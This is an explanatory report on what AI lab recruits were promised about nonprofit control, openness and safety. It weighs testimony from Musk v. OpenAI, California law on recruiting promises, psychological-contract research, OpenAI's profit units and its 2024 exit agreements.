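# What AI lab staff were promised: recruiting pitches and employee testimony as evidence

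## Background: the labs, the lawsuit and the kinds of evidence

A recruiting pitch is what an AI lab or its staff say in talks, job adverts and interviews to persuade someone to work there. Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described pitches that went well beyond pay and interesting work. Some remember hearing that a nonprofit would stay in control, others that researchers would publish openly or that safety would come before profit. They have given these accounts in testimony, court papers and resignation letters, and to reporters.

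The accounts matter because the labs' founding documents leave so much undefined. In its 2015 certificate of incorporation, for example, OpenAI committed to open-source its technology "when applicable", but gave no test for when that would be. A recruit who wanted to know what the phrase meant in practice had to ask someone. A definite answer from a person with authority was an assurance, meaning a statement that the lab will or will not do something, on which a hearer could reasonably rely. People acted on such answers, sometimes by turning down other work. What leaders told recruits is therefore some of the best available evidence of how those leaders interpreted their labs' vague documents at the time.

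This evidence also has an obvious weakness, because recruiters are selling something. An interviewer who describes a careful and open laboratory may be voicing a hope, or reporting a policy that someone more senior can change the following year. A former employee's recollection is direct evidence that somebody said the words, but further argument is needed to show that the lab had bound itself. The case is stronger when people who had different interviewers remember the same assurance, since it can't then be explained by one enthusiastic interviewer.

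### The labs and who owns them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has changed its legal form more than its rivals, and most of the disputed promises concern those changes. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, meaning it could earn money and pay salaries but had no shareholders to receive its profits. Its eleven founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and Elon Musk. They worried about what would happen if any one person or for-profit company controlled AI, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

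In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that puts benefit to humanity and safety ahead of profit. It concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defined there as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would try to keep conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders from compromising broad benefit. It also made an unusually concrete commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, though it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It named no outside body that could enforce the commitment. OpenAI also predicted in the Charter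 that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, a more guarded position than many people remember.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company, a subsidiary that limited returns for investors and staff to a set multiple. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. "Nonprofit control" refers to this arrangement, in which OpenAI's nonprofit board governs the company that builds and sells its AI.

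OpenAI planned to remove its business from the control of the nonprofit's board, but abandoned that plan in May 2025. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake and Microsoft received 27 percent. In June 2026 the company filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing, at a valuation of $852 billion. It remained "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

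That "technically" points to a distinction that is easy to miss in the testimony, between "we are a nonprofit" and "a nonprofit controls us." The first claim no longer described the staff's employer once OpenAI had moved them into the capped-profit company. The second is still formally true in 2026, but people disagree about how much control the nonprofit has in practice.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation owned by its founders, staff and outside investors, and a separate trust can choose some of its directors. Google formed Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, in 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Google's parent company, Alphabet, wholly owns the laboratory.

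### Musk v. OpenAI

Much of the sworn evidence about OpenAI's early years exists because Musk sued. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million over several years. Michigan Public reported that by 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Recruitment was therefore one reason for the change that recruits later complained about. Musk wanted control of the new arm, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. He sued in San Francisco in February 2024, then in the federal court for the Northern District of California that August. The federal case is formally *Musk v. Altman*.

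Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had dropped OpenAI's founding mission and profited from doing so. His lawyers argued that after 2019 the nonprofit had become a "shell", as employees and intellectual property moved into the for-profit subsidiary, and that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 the company gave up its commitments to open-sourcing and safety. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary, that his donations came without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor, having launched his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued.

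Musk failed in an early attempt to block the restructuring before trial. In Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, his lawyer Marc Toberoff looked ahead to a jury confirming what Altman knew when he accepted the donations. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said jurors would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk, at the founding, that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). She thought Musk's evidence was sufficient to put the question to them, which is a much lower standard than finding his claim true.

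The jurors never ruled on Musk's allegation that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland with jury selection on 27 April 2026 and ran for three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. This was the first question on the verdict form, and they went no further, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who accepted the finding the same day. Fortune (2026) quoted the court's conclusion that the claims "of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment are dismissed as untimely". The related claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed along with them.

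The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, was three years in this case. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm Musk complained of had taken place before 2021, which would make a suit filed in 2024 too late. To accept that defence, the jurors had to decide when Musk knew of the conduct he was complaining about, but not whether that conduct broke a promise. Their finding is equally consistent with Altman having made Musk a firm promise and broken it in 2019, and with Altman having promised nothing. The verdict therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its word or that Musk once had a good claim.

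Even a verdict on the merits would not have established what OpenAI promised its staff. Musk was a donor and co-founder, and the claims that reached the jury concerned whether his gifts created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and whether the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. What a research engineer heard over lunch in 2017 might have been background, but the jury had no reason to rule on it. The jurors also did not decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which bears more directly on hiring. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, OpenAI argued that Musk had unclean hands because he had tried to hire its employees away for a rival AI business.

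The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported the day after the verdict that Musk had called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, and had spoken of a "substantial amount of evidence" behind the jury's finding. It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed as of December 2026. If Musk wins on the deadline issue, the case will probably return to the lower court. That would reopen the question of what Altman promised him, but the appeal ruling itself would not settle it.

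### Kinds of evidence

The trial produced testimony under oath, but most of what employees have reported about their hiring reached the public less formally. Two features separate the formal kinds of evidence from the rest. People speaking under oath, or under an equivalent penalty, risk prosecution for a deliberate lie, and those under cross-examination must answer questions from the other side's lawyer, who can ask about exact words, dates, money and grudges. The table lists the kinds of evidence from most to least formal.

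| Kind of evidence | Is the speaker under oath? | Can the other side cross-examine? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed documents, such as offer letters and equity agreements | No | Only the people who wrote or signed them, if they testify |
| Trial testimony | Yes | Yes, in front of the judge and jury |
| Declarations: written statements of fact signed under penalty of perjury | In effect, yes | Not on paper; only if the author later testifies |
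| Unsworn briefs | No | No |
| Resignation letters | No | Only if the author later testifies |
| Named interviews | No | No, though a reporter can press for detail |
| Anonymous interviews | No | No, and readers cannot judge who is speaking |

Signed documents rank first as evidence, even though they are not sworn, because their wording is fixed and readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of it. But they can leave out relevant subjects. An offer letter, for example, may state the salary and start date in full without mentioning the future of the nonprofit. The exit agreements that some employees signed also matter because they could discourage people from talking at all.

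Trial testimony has the best safeguards, but lawyers choose the witnesses and the questions. The dispute in *Musk v. OpenAI* was over a donor's gifts, so an employee's hiring conversation would come up only if one side thought it useful. A lack of testimony about recruitment is therefore weak evidence that nothing was said to recruits.

A court filing may contain no sworn facts. An amicus brief, for example, is a filing offered to help the court by people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file one in April 2025. The arguments in such a brief are not testimony, even if a sworn declaration is attached. Lawyers' statements to a jury are not testimony either. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy was arguing for a client when she told the court that Musk's money came with no strings attached, and so were Musk's lawyers when they called the nonprofit a shell.

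Resignation letters and interviews have no legal safeguards against false claims, but some have other checks. A person who writes under their own name can expect former colleagues to object to anything they know to be false. That check mostly disappears when the source is anonymous. The reporter may know who the source is and may have compared their account with other people's, but readers have to trust that the reporter was careful. Several anonymous sources are better than one, provided they had independent knowledge and are not repeating the same office story.

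A witness in 2026 can be honest, sworn and well questioned and still be wrong about an interview in 2016, so the formality of testimony is a poor guide to its accuracy when the events are that old. A contemporaneous record, meaning a document made at the time of the events, avoids much of this problem, even if it is only an email or a page of notes. Brockman's personal journal, for example, was among the evidence at the Oakland trial. A private journal is not written under oath, and its author may be self-serving or in a bad mood, but he cannot tailor an entry to a lawsuit he does not yet know about. The most useful evidence combines a record from the time with live testimony from a witness who has to explain it under questioning. Most employees' accounts of how they were recruited lack at least one of these, and some lack both.

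### Joining cohorts

OpenAI's pitch to recruits changed over time, so a question about what it told staff should specify a year. A joining cohort is the group of people a lab hired in the same period, who heard roughly the same pitch. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 joined a young nonprofit with no commercial subsidiary, no Charter and Musk still on the board. A recruit in the autumn of 2018 was also joining a nonprofit, but could read the Charter before accepting. From 2019 the offer came from a capped-profit company with outside investors, and a recruit could hope to share in its profits. By 2023, recruits were joining a company famous for ChatGPT, with $13 billion of investment from Microsoft. They would almost certainly have known that OpenAI had a commercial side, but could still have believed that a nonprofit board had final authority over it.

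Two former employees who contradict each other may both be telling the truth if they were hired at different times. A 2023 recruit's statement that nobody promised open publication is not evidence against a 2016 recruit's statement that somebody did. Disagreement between people hired at about the same time is more informative, and so is agreement between people who had different interviewers. Dates also help to check memory. Anyone who joined in 2016 and recalls reading the Charter before signing is misremembering, because the Charter was written later. That is a natural mistake, but it is a reason to treat the rest of the recollection with some care.

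Hiring cohorts are only a rough guide to what staff were told. A safety researcher and a sales manager hired in the same month probably heard different things, and much depended on who recruited them. An employee who joined in 2016 and stayed through the 2019 reorganisation may also have heard new assurances then, from managers who wanted to retain staff. After several years, that person may find it hard to separate what persuaded them to join from what persuaded them to stay.

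Staff at the other labs can also be divided by when they joined. Anthropic's founding group of 2021 had left OpenAI together and needed little persuading to join, unlike the strangers the company hired later. At DeepMind, the obvious dividing points are the sale to Google in 2014 and the merger with Google Brain in 2023. Only people who joined before the sale could have chosen DeepMind as an independent company.

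## What counts as a promise to a recruit

A recruit may hear facts, forecasts, hopes and commitments in one interview, and may later remember all of them as promises. The law uses the word more narrowly. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines a promise as a "manifestation of intention to act or refrain from acting in a specified way", made so that the hearer can justifiably take it as a commitment (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Introduction*). Whether a statement meets this definition depends on how a reasonable listener would have understood it, regardless of the speaker's private reservations or the listener's private hopes.

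### Five answers to the same question

Suppose a nonprofit board controls an AI lab, and the lab wants to hire a researcher who has an offer from an advertising company for $150,000 a year more. She tells the lab's recruiter that she would accept the lower salary to work somewhere that investors don't run, and asks whether the nonprofit will stay in charge. She joins, and three years later the lab moves its business out of the board's control. Whether the lab has broken a promise to her depends on how the recruiter answered.

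| Kind of statement | What she hears or reads | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Description of how things are now | "The nonprofit's board controls the company." | Nothing that happens later. The statement was false only if the board lacked control on the day. |
| Prediction | "I can't see that changing." | Nothing, if the recruiter was simply wrong. He misled her if he didn't believe it. |
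| Statement of aims | "We want to keep the nonprofit in charge." | Not the change by itself. She has a complaint if the lab never had the aim, or dropped it without trying. |
| Assurance | "The nonprofit will stay in control. You can count on that." | The loss of control, even if the speaker was sincere and the lab had good reasons. |
| Written term | A clause in her offer letter saying that the nonprofit will keep the power to appoint most of the directors | Whatever the clause rules out, and nothing else. |

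It is easiest to check whether the statement covered the future. A description of the present doesn't, although a listener can easily hear "the board controls the company" as "the board will always control the company". The legal scholar Samuel Williston explains in his treatise on contracts, under *Requirements Of A Promise*, that people can also guarantee a present fact, in effect agreeing to be liable if it is false. A recruiter who guaranteed that the board was in control today would be liable if it wasn't, but not if it lost control next year.

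Assurances differ from aims mostly in being more definite. "We want" and "we hope" allow for failure, while "we will" does not. Phrases like "we are committed to" are harder to classify, and I doubt that any rule can sort them without the rest of the conversation as context.

The content of a promise can be vague, as well as its verb. A nonprofit's "control" of a lab might mean appointing the directors, vetoing a sale or owning most of the shares. If the nonprofit still chooses the directors but the lab sells three-quarters of the shares to investors, people could disagree in good faith about whether the lab has kept its word.

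Whether a sentence is a prediction or an assurance can depend on the speaker's authority. If a future colleague says over lunch that "the nonprofit will stay in control," he is making a prediction, however confident he sounds, because he has no say in the matter. The same sentence from the chief executive is much closer to an assurance. But even he can't guarantee nonprofit control, because the arrangement is meant to let the board overrule him. He can promise only that he won't propose or support a change. A promise not to make one would have to come from the board, whose members may be different in three years.

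Reliance depends on whether the hearer acted on the assurance. If the researcher turned down the advertising company because of the recruiter's answer, she relied on it, and the difference in salary roughly measures how much. If she had already turned the company down before she asked, the assurance was just as firm, but she gave up nothing because of it. Her reliance also has to be reasonable, which it would not be if the recruiter had warned her that he couldn't speak for the board. A written term, by contrast, can bind the lab even if she barely noticed it when she signed.

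Whether someone was honest is a separate question from whether he broke a promise. Williston wrote in *Promises And Predictions* that a prediction of future events "is at best a statement of opinion". Failing to perform a promise is not in itself fraud, but someone who makes a promise while intending not to perform it has misrepresented his intention. The recruiter in the example could deceive the researcher without promising her anything, by predicting stability after seeing the plans for a conversion. A chief executive could also break a firm assurance without having lied.

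### The psychological contract

Employees do not usually sort what they hear this carefully. The organisational psychologist Denise Rousseau developed the idea of the psychological contract, which is an employee's belief about what they and their employer owe each other, written or not. It can form before anyone at the company has spoken. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Denise Rousseau on understanding the psychological contract*, she described an "anticipatory" version that people bring with them when they join. The researcher might arrive with firm ideas about how nonprofits behave, hear only a description of the current board, and conclude that the lab owes her nonprofit control for as long as she works there.

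If the lab changes, she may feel just as wronged as someone who received an assurance from the chief executive. *When employees feel betrayed* (Morrison and Robinson, 1997) uses "violation" for the anger and betrayal that often follow when employees believe their organisation has failed to meet an obligation. The definition depends on the employee's belief, so a violation can be a real experience even if the employer never agreed to the obligation.

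Such experiences are common. *Violating the Psychological Contract* (Robinson and Rousseau, 1994) surveyed 128 graduates of a management programme at graduation, just after they had been recruited, and again two years later. By the second survey, 54.8 percent reported that their employer had violated the psychological contract. Those who did were more likely to have left, and tended to have less trust in the employer, lower satisfaction and less intention to stay. The timing of the first survey is a strength, since it reached people before they had spent much time in the job. But the 54.8 percent figure counts employees' own reports, not promises that an independent observer found employers had made and broken. The sample was also small and included only management graduates.

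Later studies tested more directly whether people must have heard a promise to perceive a breach. In *Do Promises Matter?*, Montes and Zweig (2009) gave invented job histories to 558 undergraduates and then to 441 employees, varying what the employer had promised separately from what it delivered. In the student version, as described in ABC News' *Does Your Boss Break Promises?*, half the students read that a recruiter had made seven specific promises, on matters such as bonuses, training and support with personal problems, and the other half did not. Each then read that, three years later, the employer had provided all seven benefits, five of them or only three. The number of benefits delivered influenced the students' judgements more than the promises did. In a third study, Montes and Zweig measured promises and delivery over time among 383 employees. They concluded that perceptions of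 breach "can exist in the absence of promises", and that promises played a negligible role in predicting feelings of violation.

These results should lower the weight given to a former employee's statement, without details, that a lab broke its word. If people feel a breach about as readily without a promise as with one, the feeling is good evidence that the lab disappointed them but poor evidence of what it told them. The experiments are limited here because reading about an imaginary bonus is different from giving up a real salary for a cause, and someone who chose a job for its mission may pay closer attention to what people said about it. The 1994 figure also doesn't suggest that complaints are usually baseless, since some of those employers had presumably made real promises and broken them. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what was said, who said it and on what occasion, and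 even then the employee may misremember.

### What California law would make of it

Most of the American staff at these labs work in California, so its law is the natural one to apply, though Google DeepMind's London employees come under English law. Under California law, employment with no specified term is by default "at will", meaning that either side can end it on notice (ALFA International's *2024 Labor & Employment Compendium* quotes the statute). Most disputes about hiring promises have therefore concerned job security, and anyone applying those cases to promises about a lab's mission has to argue by analogy.

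The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996). Andrew Lazar alleged that he was president of his family's restaurant-equipment company in New York, earning $120,000 a year, when Rykoff-Sexton began recruiting him for a job in Los Angeles. He said he would move only if the job was secure and came with significant raises, and the company's executives assured him of both. When he asked for a written contract, they refused, saying it was unnecessary because "our word is our bond." According to Lazar, they already knew that the company was doing badly, that it was planning a merger that would eliminate his position, and that its policy limited annual raises to 2 or 3 percent. Rykoff dismissed him about two years after he started. Because Rykoff had challenged the claims before any trial, the court had to assume that these allegations were true, and it decided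 only whether they would amount to fraud.

Lazar brought eight claims over this episode, including breach of contract, promissory estoppel, fraud and a claim under the Labor Code. The researcher in the example could try the same four, with very different prospects.

**Breach of contract.** She would have to show that continued nonprofit control was part of what the lab gave her in exchange for her work. The contract need not be written. The California Supreme Court's opinion in *Lazar* discusses an earlier case in which a jury found that an employer had breached an implied contract not to dismiss a welder without good cause. A description, a prediction or a statement of aims would still fail, because none of them commits the lab to anything. An assurance might succeed, but a court would want to know what "control" meant and how losing it had harmed her. If the lab kept paying her salary and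 the restructuring made her shares more valuable, she might struggle to show any financial loss. A written term with a stated remedy would avoid most of these problems.

**Promissory estoppel** lets a court enforce a promise that was not part of a bargain when someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* presents it as one of several theories that lawyers routinely plead together. Courts in many states will not apply it to help someone who leaves a job for an at-will position that never materialises. But in California, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), an employer can be liable for the income a recruit lost by leaving a previous job in reliance on its promises, even if that job was also at will. The researcher gave up an offer instead of a job, so she would first have to prove that she would otherwise have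 taken it. She would also face the objection that for three years she got what she had accepted the lower salary for, because the nonprofit did stay in charge.

She would not need an enforceable contract to claim **promissory fraud**. The California Supreme Court listed the elements of fraud as a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, intent to make the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance and resulting damage. A promise implies that the speaker intends to keep it, so a promise made without that intention is a false statement about the present. Her claim fails if the chief executive meant what he said and changed his mind two years later, but it becomes strong if she can produce a memo from the month before the promise in which he set out a plan to end nonprofit control. A successful claimant can recover losses such as moving costs and the income and security of the old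 job.

The court also required anyone suing a company for fraud to name the people who made the statements and to say what authority they had, whom they spoke to, what they said or wrote, and when. "Everyone told us the nonprofit would stay in charge" would not be enough. These details are useful outside court too, because they separate an assurance from office talk.

Direct proof of a speaker's intentions is rare, but courts allow people to infer them. In *White v. Smule, Inc.* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case, Kenneth White had moved his family from Washington to the Bay Area to become lead project manager at a music-app company. An executive had told him that the company needed someone to build and run a project-management team, which could take up to two years. The company eliminated his job five months after he started, and within two weeks of receiving his multi-year improvement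 plan. The executive then gave conflicting accounts of whether White had lacked the necessary skills. The court did not find that the company had lied, but it held that a jury could infer that the company had never intended to employ anyone in the role as described and had wanted only advice. By the same reasoning, a lab that restructured a few months after giving an assurance would raise suspicion about its original intentions. A restructuring five years later would be much weaker evidence, because so much else could have changed.

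**Labor Code sections 970 and 972.** White's claim rested on section 970 of the California Labor Code, which prohibits employers from using statements they know are false, whether spoken, written or advertised, to persuade people to move for work. The legislature passed it to protect migrant workers, but courts have also applied it to professionals. Section 972 lets the worker recover double damages, and section 971 makes a violation a misdemeanour.

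The statute covers only some subjects, including the "kind, character, or existence" of the work, how long it will last and the pay, but not who controls the company. The researcher could argue that working for a nonprofit-controlled lab is a different kind of work, but that argument is weak because her daily tasks might be the same under either owner. A knowingly false statement that she would be free to publish her results, or would lead a safety team, fits much better because it describes the job itself. Either way, she must also have changed her residence to take the job, so a recruit who already lived across town would have no claim.

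### When the letter says it is the whole agreement

Many offer letters contain a clause saying that the letter is the complete agreement. White signed one stating that his employment was at will and that any promises or representations outside the letter "are not valid and are not binding on Smule". The California Court of Appeal held that he could not reasonably have relied on talk of a long-term job after signing and understanding that letter. The court followed the state supreme court's decision in *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*, in which a recruit heard that the employer wanted "a long-term fix, not a Band-Aid" and then signed a letter allowing termination "at any time". Proskauer's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide, Inc* (2006) reports that his fraud claim failed for lack of justifiable reliance.

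White's letter did not defeat the other part of his case, which was about the kind of work he would do. The court noted that the right to dismiss someone at will does not give an employer "carte blanche to lie" to them about everything else. The same reasoning would help the researcher, because the lab can have the right to dismiss her and still assure her about who will control it. An at-will clause alone should therefore not make her reliance on that assurance unreasonable.

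A whole-agreement clause is a bigger obstacle, especially to a contract claim. The Restatement does not require people to intend legal consequences when they make a promise, but a stated intention that a promise should not affect legal relations may prevent a contract from forming, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*. A lab whose letter disclaims all outside promises has come close to stating that intention. A fraud claim is more likely to survive, though the researcher would have to explain why she trusted a conversation when the letter disclaimed any promises made outside it. Much therefore depends on the wording of each lab's agreements.

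Timing can matter as much as wording. In Proskauer's *Blitz v. Fluor Enterprises, Inc* (2004), a recruit who had worked at Raytheon in New Jersey for 12 years said he wanted permanent work, and Fluor told him it was hiring him on a long-term basis. Fluor presented an at-will agreement only after he had accepted the job and resigned from Raytheon. He signed it after hearing that the company would not enforce it. His fraud claim could go ahead. A clause is weaker evidence that a recruit never relied on what she was told if it arrives after she has quit her old job.

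### Don't adults discount this kind of talk?

A sceptic could accept all these distinctions and still think them irrelevant. Every employer talks up its mission, and an experienced researcher with several offers knows that whoever is recruiting her is selling the job. If she cared so much about nonprofit control, she could have asked for a written commitment to it.

This argument has considerable merit, and it rules out most general statements about benefiting humanity, which give a listener nothing definite to rely on. But it is less clear that recruits discount what they hear. Personnel Today's *Job-hop graduates failed by firms* (2000) reported the Institute for Employment Studies' view that British employers were overhyping graduate jobs, and that recruits were becoming disillusioned and leaving. Recruits who had fully discounted the hype would have had less reason to be disillusioned,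 though new graduates are admittedly easier to impress than senior researchers.

It makes sense for recruits to discount vague praise, but much less sense to discount a specific assurance from someone able to keep it. When a lab's chief executive tells a candidate that he will not support any plan to remove the board's control, he is describing his own future conduct, and she has no obvious reason to discount what he says heavily. If the assurance persuades her to accept $150,000 a year less, the lab has benefited from her belief and can hardly say afterwards that nobody should have taken it seriously.

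Lazar's failure to get a written term counts against her, but perhaps not by much. A lab might reasonably refuse to let one employee's offer letter restrict its corporate structure and still mean what its chief executive told her. She was also more careful than the objection supposes. She asked for a written contract, and the lab refused but gave her a further assurance and told her she didn't need one.

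## What recruits signed: offer letters, equity and exit agreements

Few complete offer letters from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind are public, so outsiders can't tell whether any recruit got a written term about who would control the lab. Most of what they know comes from other documents. OpenAI described some of its employee agreements when it created the capped-profit company in 2019. In 2024 former staff leaked exit documents and the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. Critics of the 2025 restructuring quoted clauses from OpenAI's operating agreement, the contract that set the company's internal rules.

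The publicly known clauses are a skewed sample, because OpenAI publicised ones that made it look good and former employees leaked ones that made it look bad. Every offer letter could contain a dull clause about publishing research, and nobody would have had a reason to reveal it.

### The 2019 agreement to put the Charter first

The closest thing to a written term about the mission is one OpenAI described on 11 March 2019, when it announced its capped-profit company, then a partnership called OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) wrote that all investors and employees signed an agreement under which the partnership's "obligation to the Charter always comes first", even if that cost them part or all of their investment or equity. Employees' paperwork began with large purple boxes to make this hard to miss, and another provision specified that the nonprofit kept control. The announcement was also a recruiting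 pitch, since it ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

The employee clearly agreed to a term accepting the risk that her equity could become worthless. If that had happened in 2021 because OpenAI stopped competing and started helping a rival, as the Charter says it might, she could not have complained. If OpenAI had instead ignored the Charter and doubled the value of her equity, that term would have given her no obvious claim, and she would also have struggled to show a financial loss.

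OpenAI's obligations under the agreement are less clear. It described the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" as advancing the aims of the Charter. A fiduciary obligation is a duty to act in someone else's interests, but this one was owed to a set of aims, which cannot sue to enforce it. The nonprofit's board, which controlled the partnership, was the obvious body to enforce the duty. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had created the duty by contract. In the operating agreement of the limited liability company that succeeded the partnership, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Contracts can be amended, and employees had no power to keep this clause unless the agreement gave them a vote on amendments.

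An employee's lawyer could reply that the employee signed an agreement with the company, and that the company's obligation to the Charter was part of what she received for her work. OpenAI called itself committed to the mission "legally and personally". But in the same passage it reserved the right to update its structure "as the world changes", so it is hard to read the 2019 paperwork as a promise that the structure would last.

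The agreement is more useful as evidence of what recruits could reasonably believe. Someone who signs a document that puts the Charter ahead of her own financial interests will naturally conclude that the company intends to follow the Charter. If she later says OpenAI told her the mission came before profit, the 2019 announcement is a record from the time that supports her account.

### Profit participation units

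Most technology companies give staff shares or options to buy them, but OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units, which Sherwood News compared to profits interests, an equity-like form of pay. In *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, Victor and Woo described the units as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. If the company never made a profit, it would owe the holders nothing.

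Recruits received units with a stated value, which "vested", or became theirs, gradually as they stayed in the job. The company had no public shares, so they could sell their units only in a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which investors buy from staff. In December 2024, for instance, about 400 current and former employees became eligible to sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a unit, according to Fortune (2024). Only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part.

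The profit cap limited what each unit could ever pay. OpenAI negotiated caps separately with each investor or employee, and the excess went to the nonprofit. The reported figure for staff was 10 times the original value, against 100 for the first investors. Suppose a researcher received units worth $1 million with a tenfold cap:

| Profits due on her units before the cap | She receives | The nonprofit receives |
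|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |

In May 2025 Altman told staff that OpenAI would replace this system with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote in the letter, reprinted in Neowin's *OpenAI will not transition into a for-profit company*, that capped profit had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. The restructuring closed that October. All holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and its value rises with the company's without a cap. If the researcher's units converted at full value and her holding grew fifteenfold, she would have $15 million.

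The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In return it got its 26 percent stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Whether this was a good deal for the nonprofit depends on how large OpenAI becomes. In 2019 the company expected that, if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. On that forecast, the nonprofit gave up more than it received. But the stake could be worth more than the old claim if OpenAI grows more modestly and its profits never reach the caps.

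The cap limited what staff could earn, so removing it probably made most of them richer, even if it broke a promise to them. A researcher who had taken the job partly because returns above the cap would go to the public could still feel that OpenAI had changed the deal, but she would be complaining on the nonprofit's behalf.

### The exit agreements

Staff also signed agreements when they left. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly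 around the time of AGI, confirmed that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

After the article appeared, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, an OpenAI spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." If the policy had not changed, OpenAI had never intended to take the money Kokotajlo thought he was giving up.

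Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in the documents since 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

Piper's follow-up for Vox on 22 May made both accounts harder to accept. It reproduced a termination letter in which OpenAI told departing staff with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Kwon had signed the letter, as had Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held staff equity. Those documents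 repeated the 60-day condition. They also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and gave it absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

The leaked correspondence also showed how OpenAI had used these powers. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. One representative refused a person's request for another week, and another warned a second person that not signing "could impact your equity". When one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his units and instead told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. Tender offers were the only practical way to sell, so this threat was nearly as serious as cancellation. The threat was also compatible with Altman's later statement that OpenAI had never clawed anything back.

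Altman's signature shows that he approved the document, but not that he read every clause, since chief executives sign long papers that lawyers prepare for them. But he signed it 13 months before he denied knowing about the condition, and Vox got no direct answer when it asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge. Kwon is less likely to have missed the condition, because the letter he signed stated it in one plain sentence. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

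OpenAI then told Vox that it would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. It began notifying them on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of past employees, and quoted a message stating that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units".

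The messages differed in important ways, and former staff compared theirs in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from that month. One had received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another's email went further and released the recipient from the clauses on disparaging the company and recruiting its staff. A third person noted that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear.

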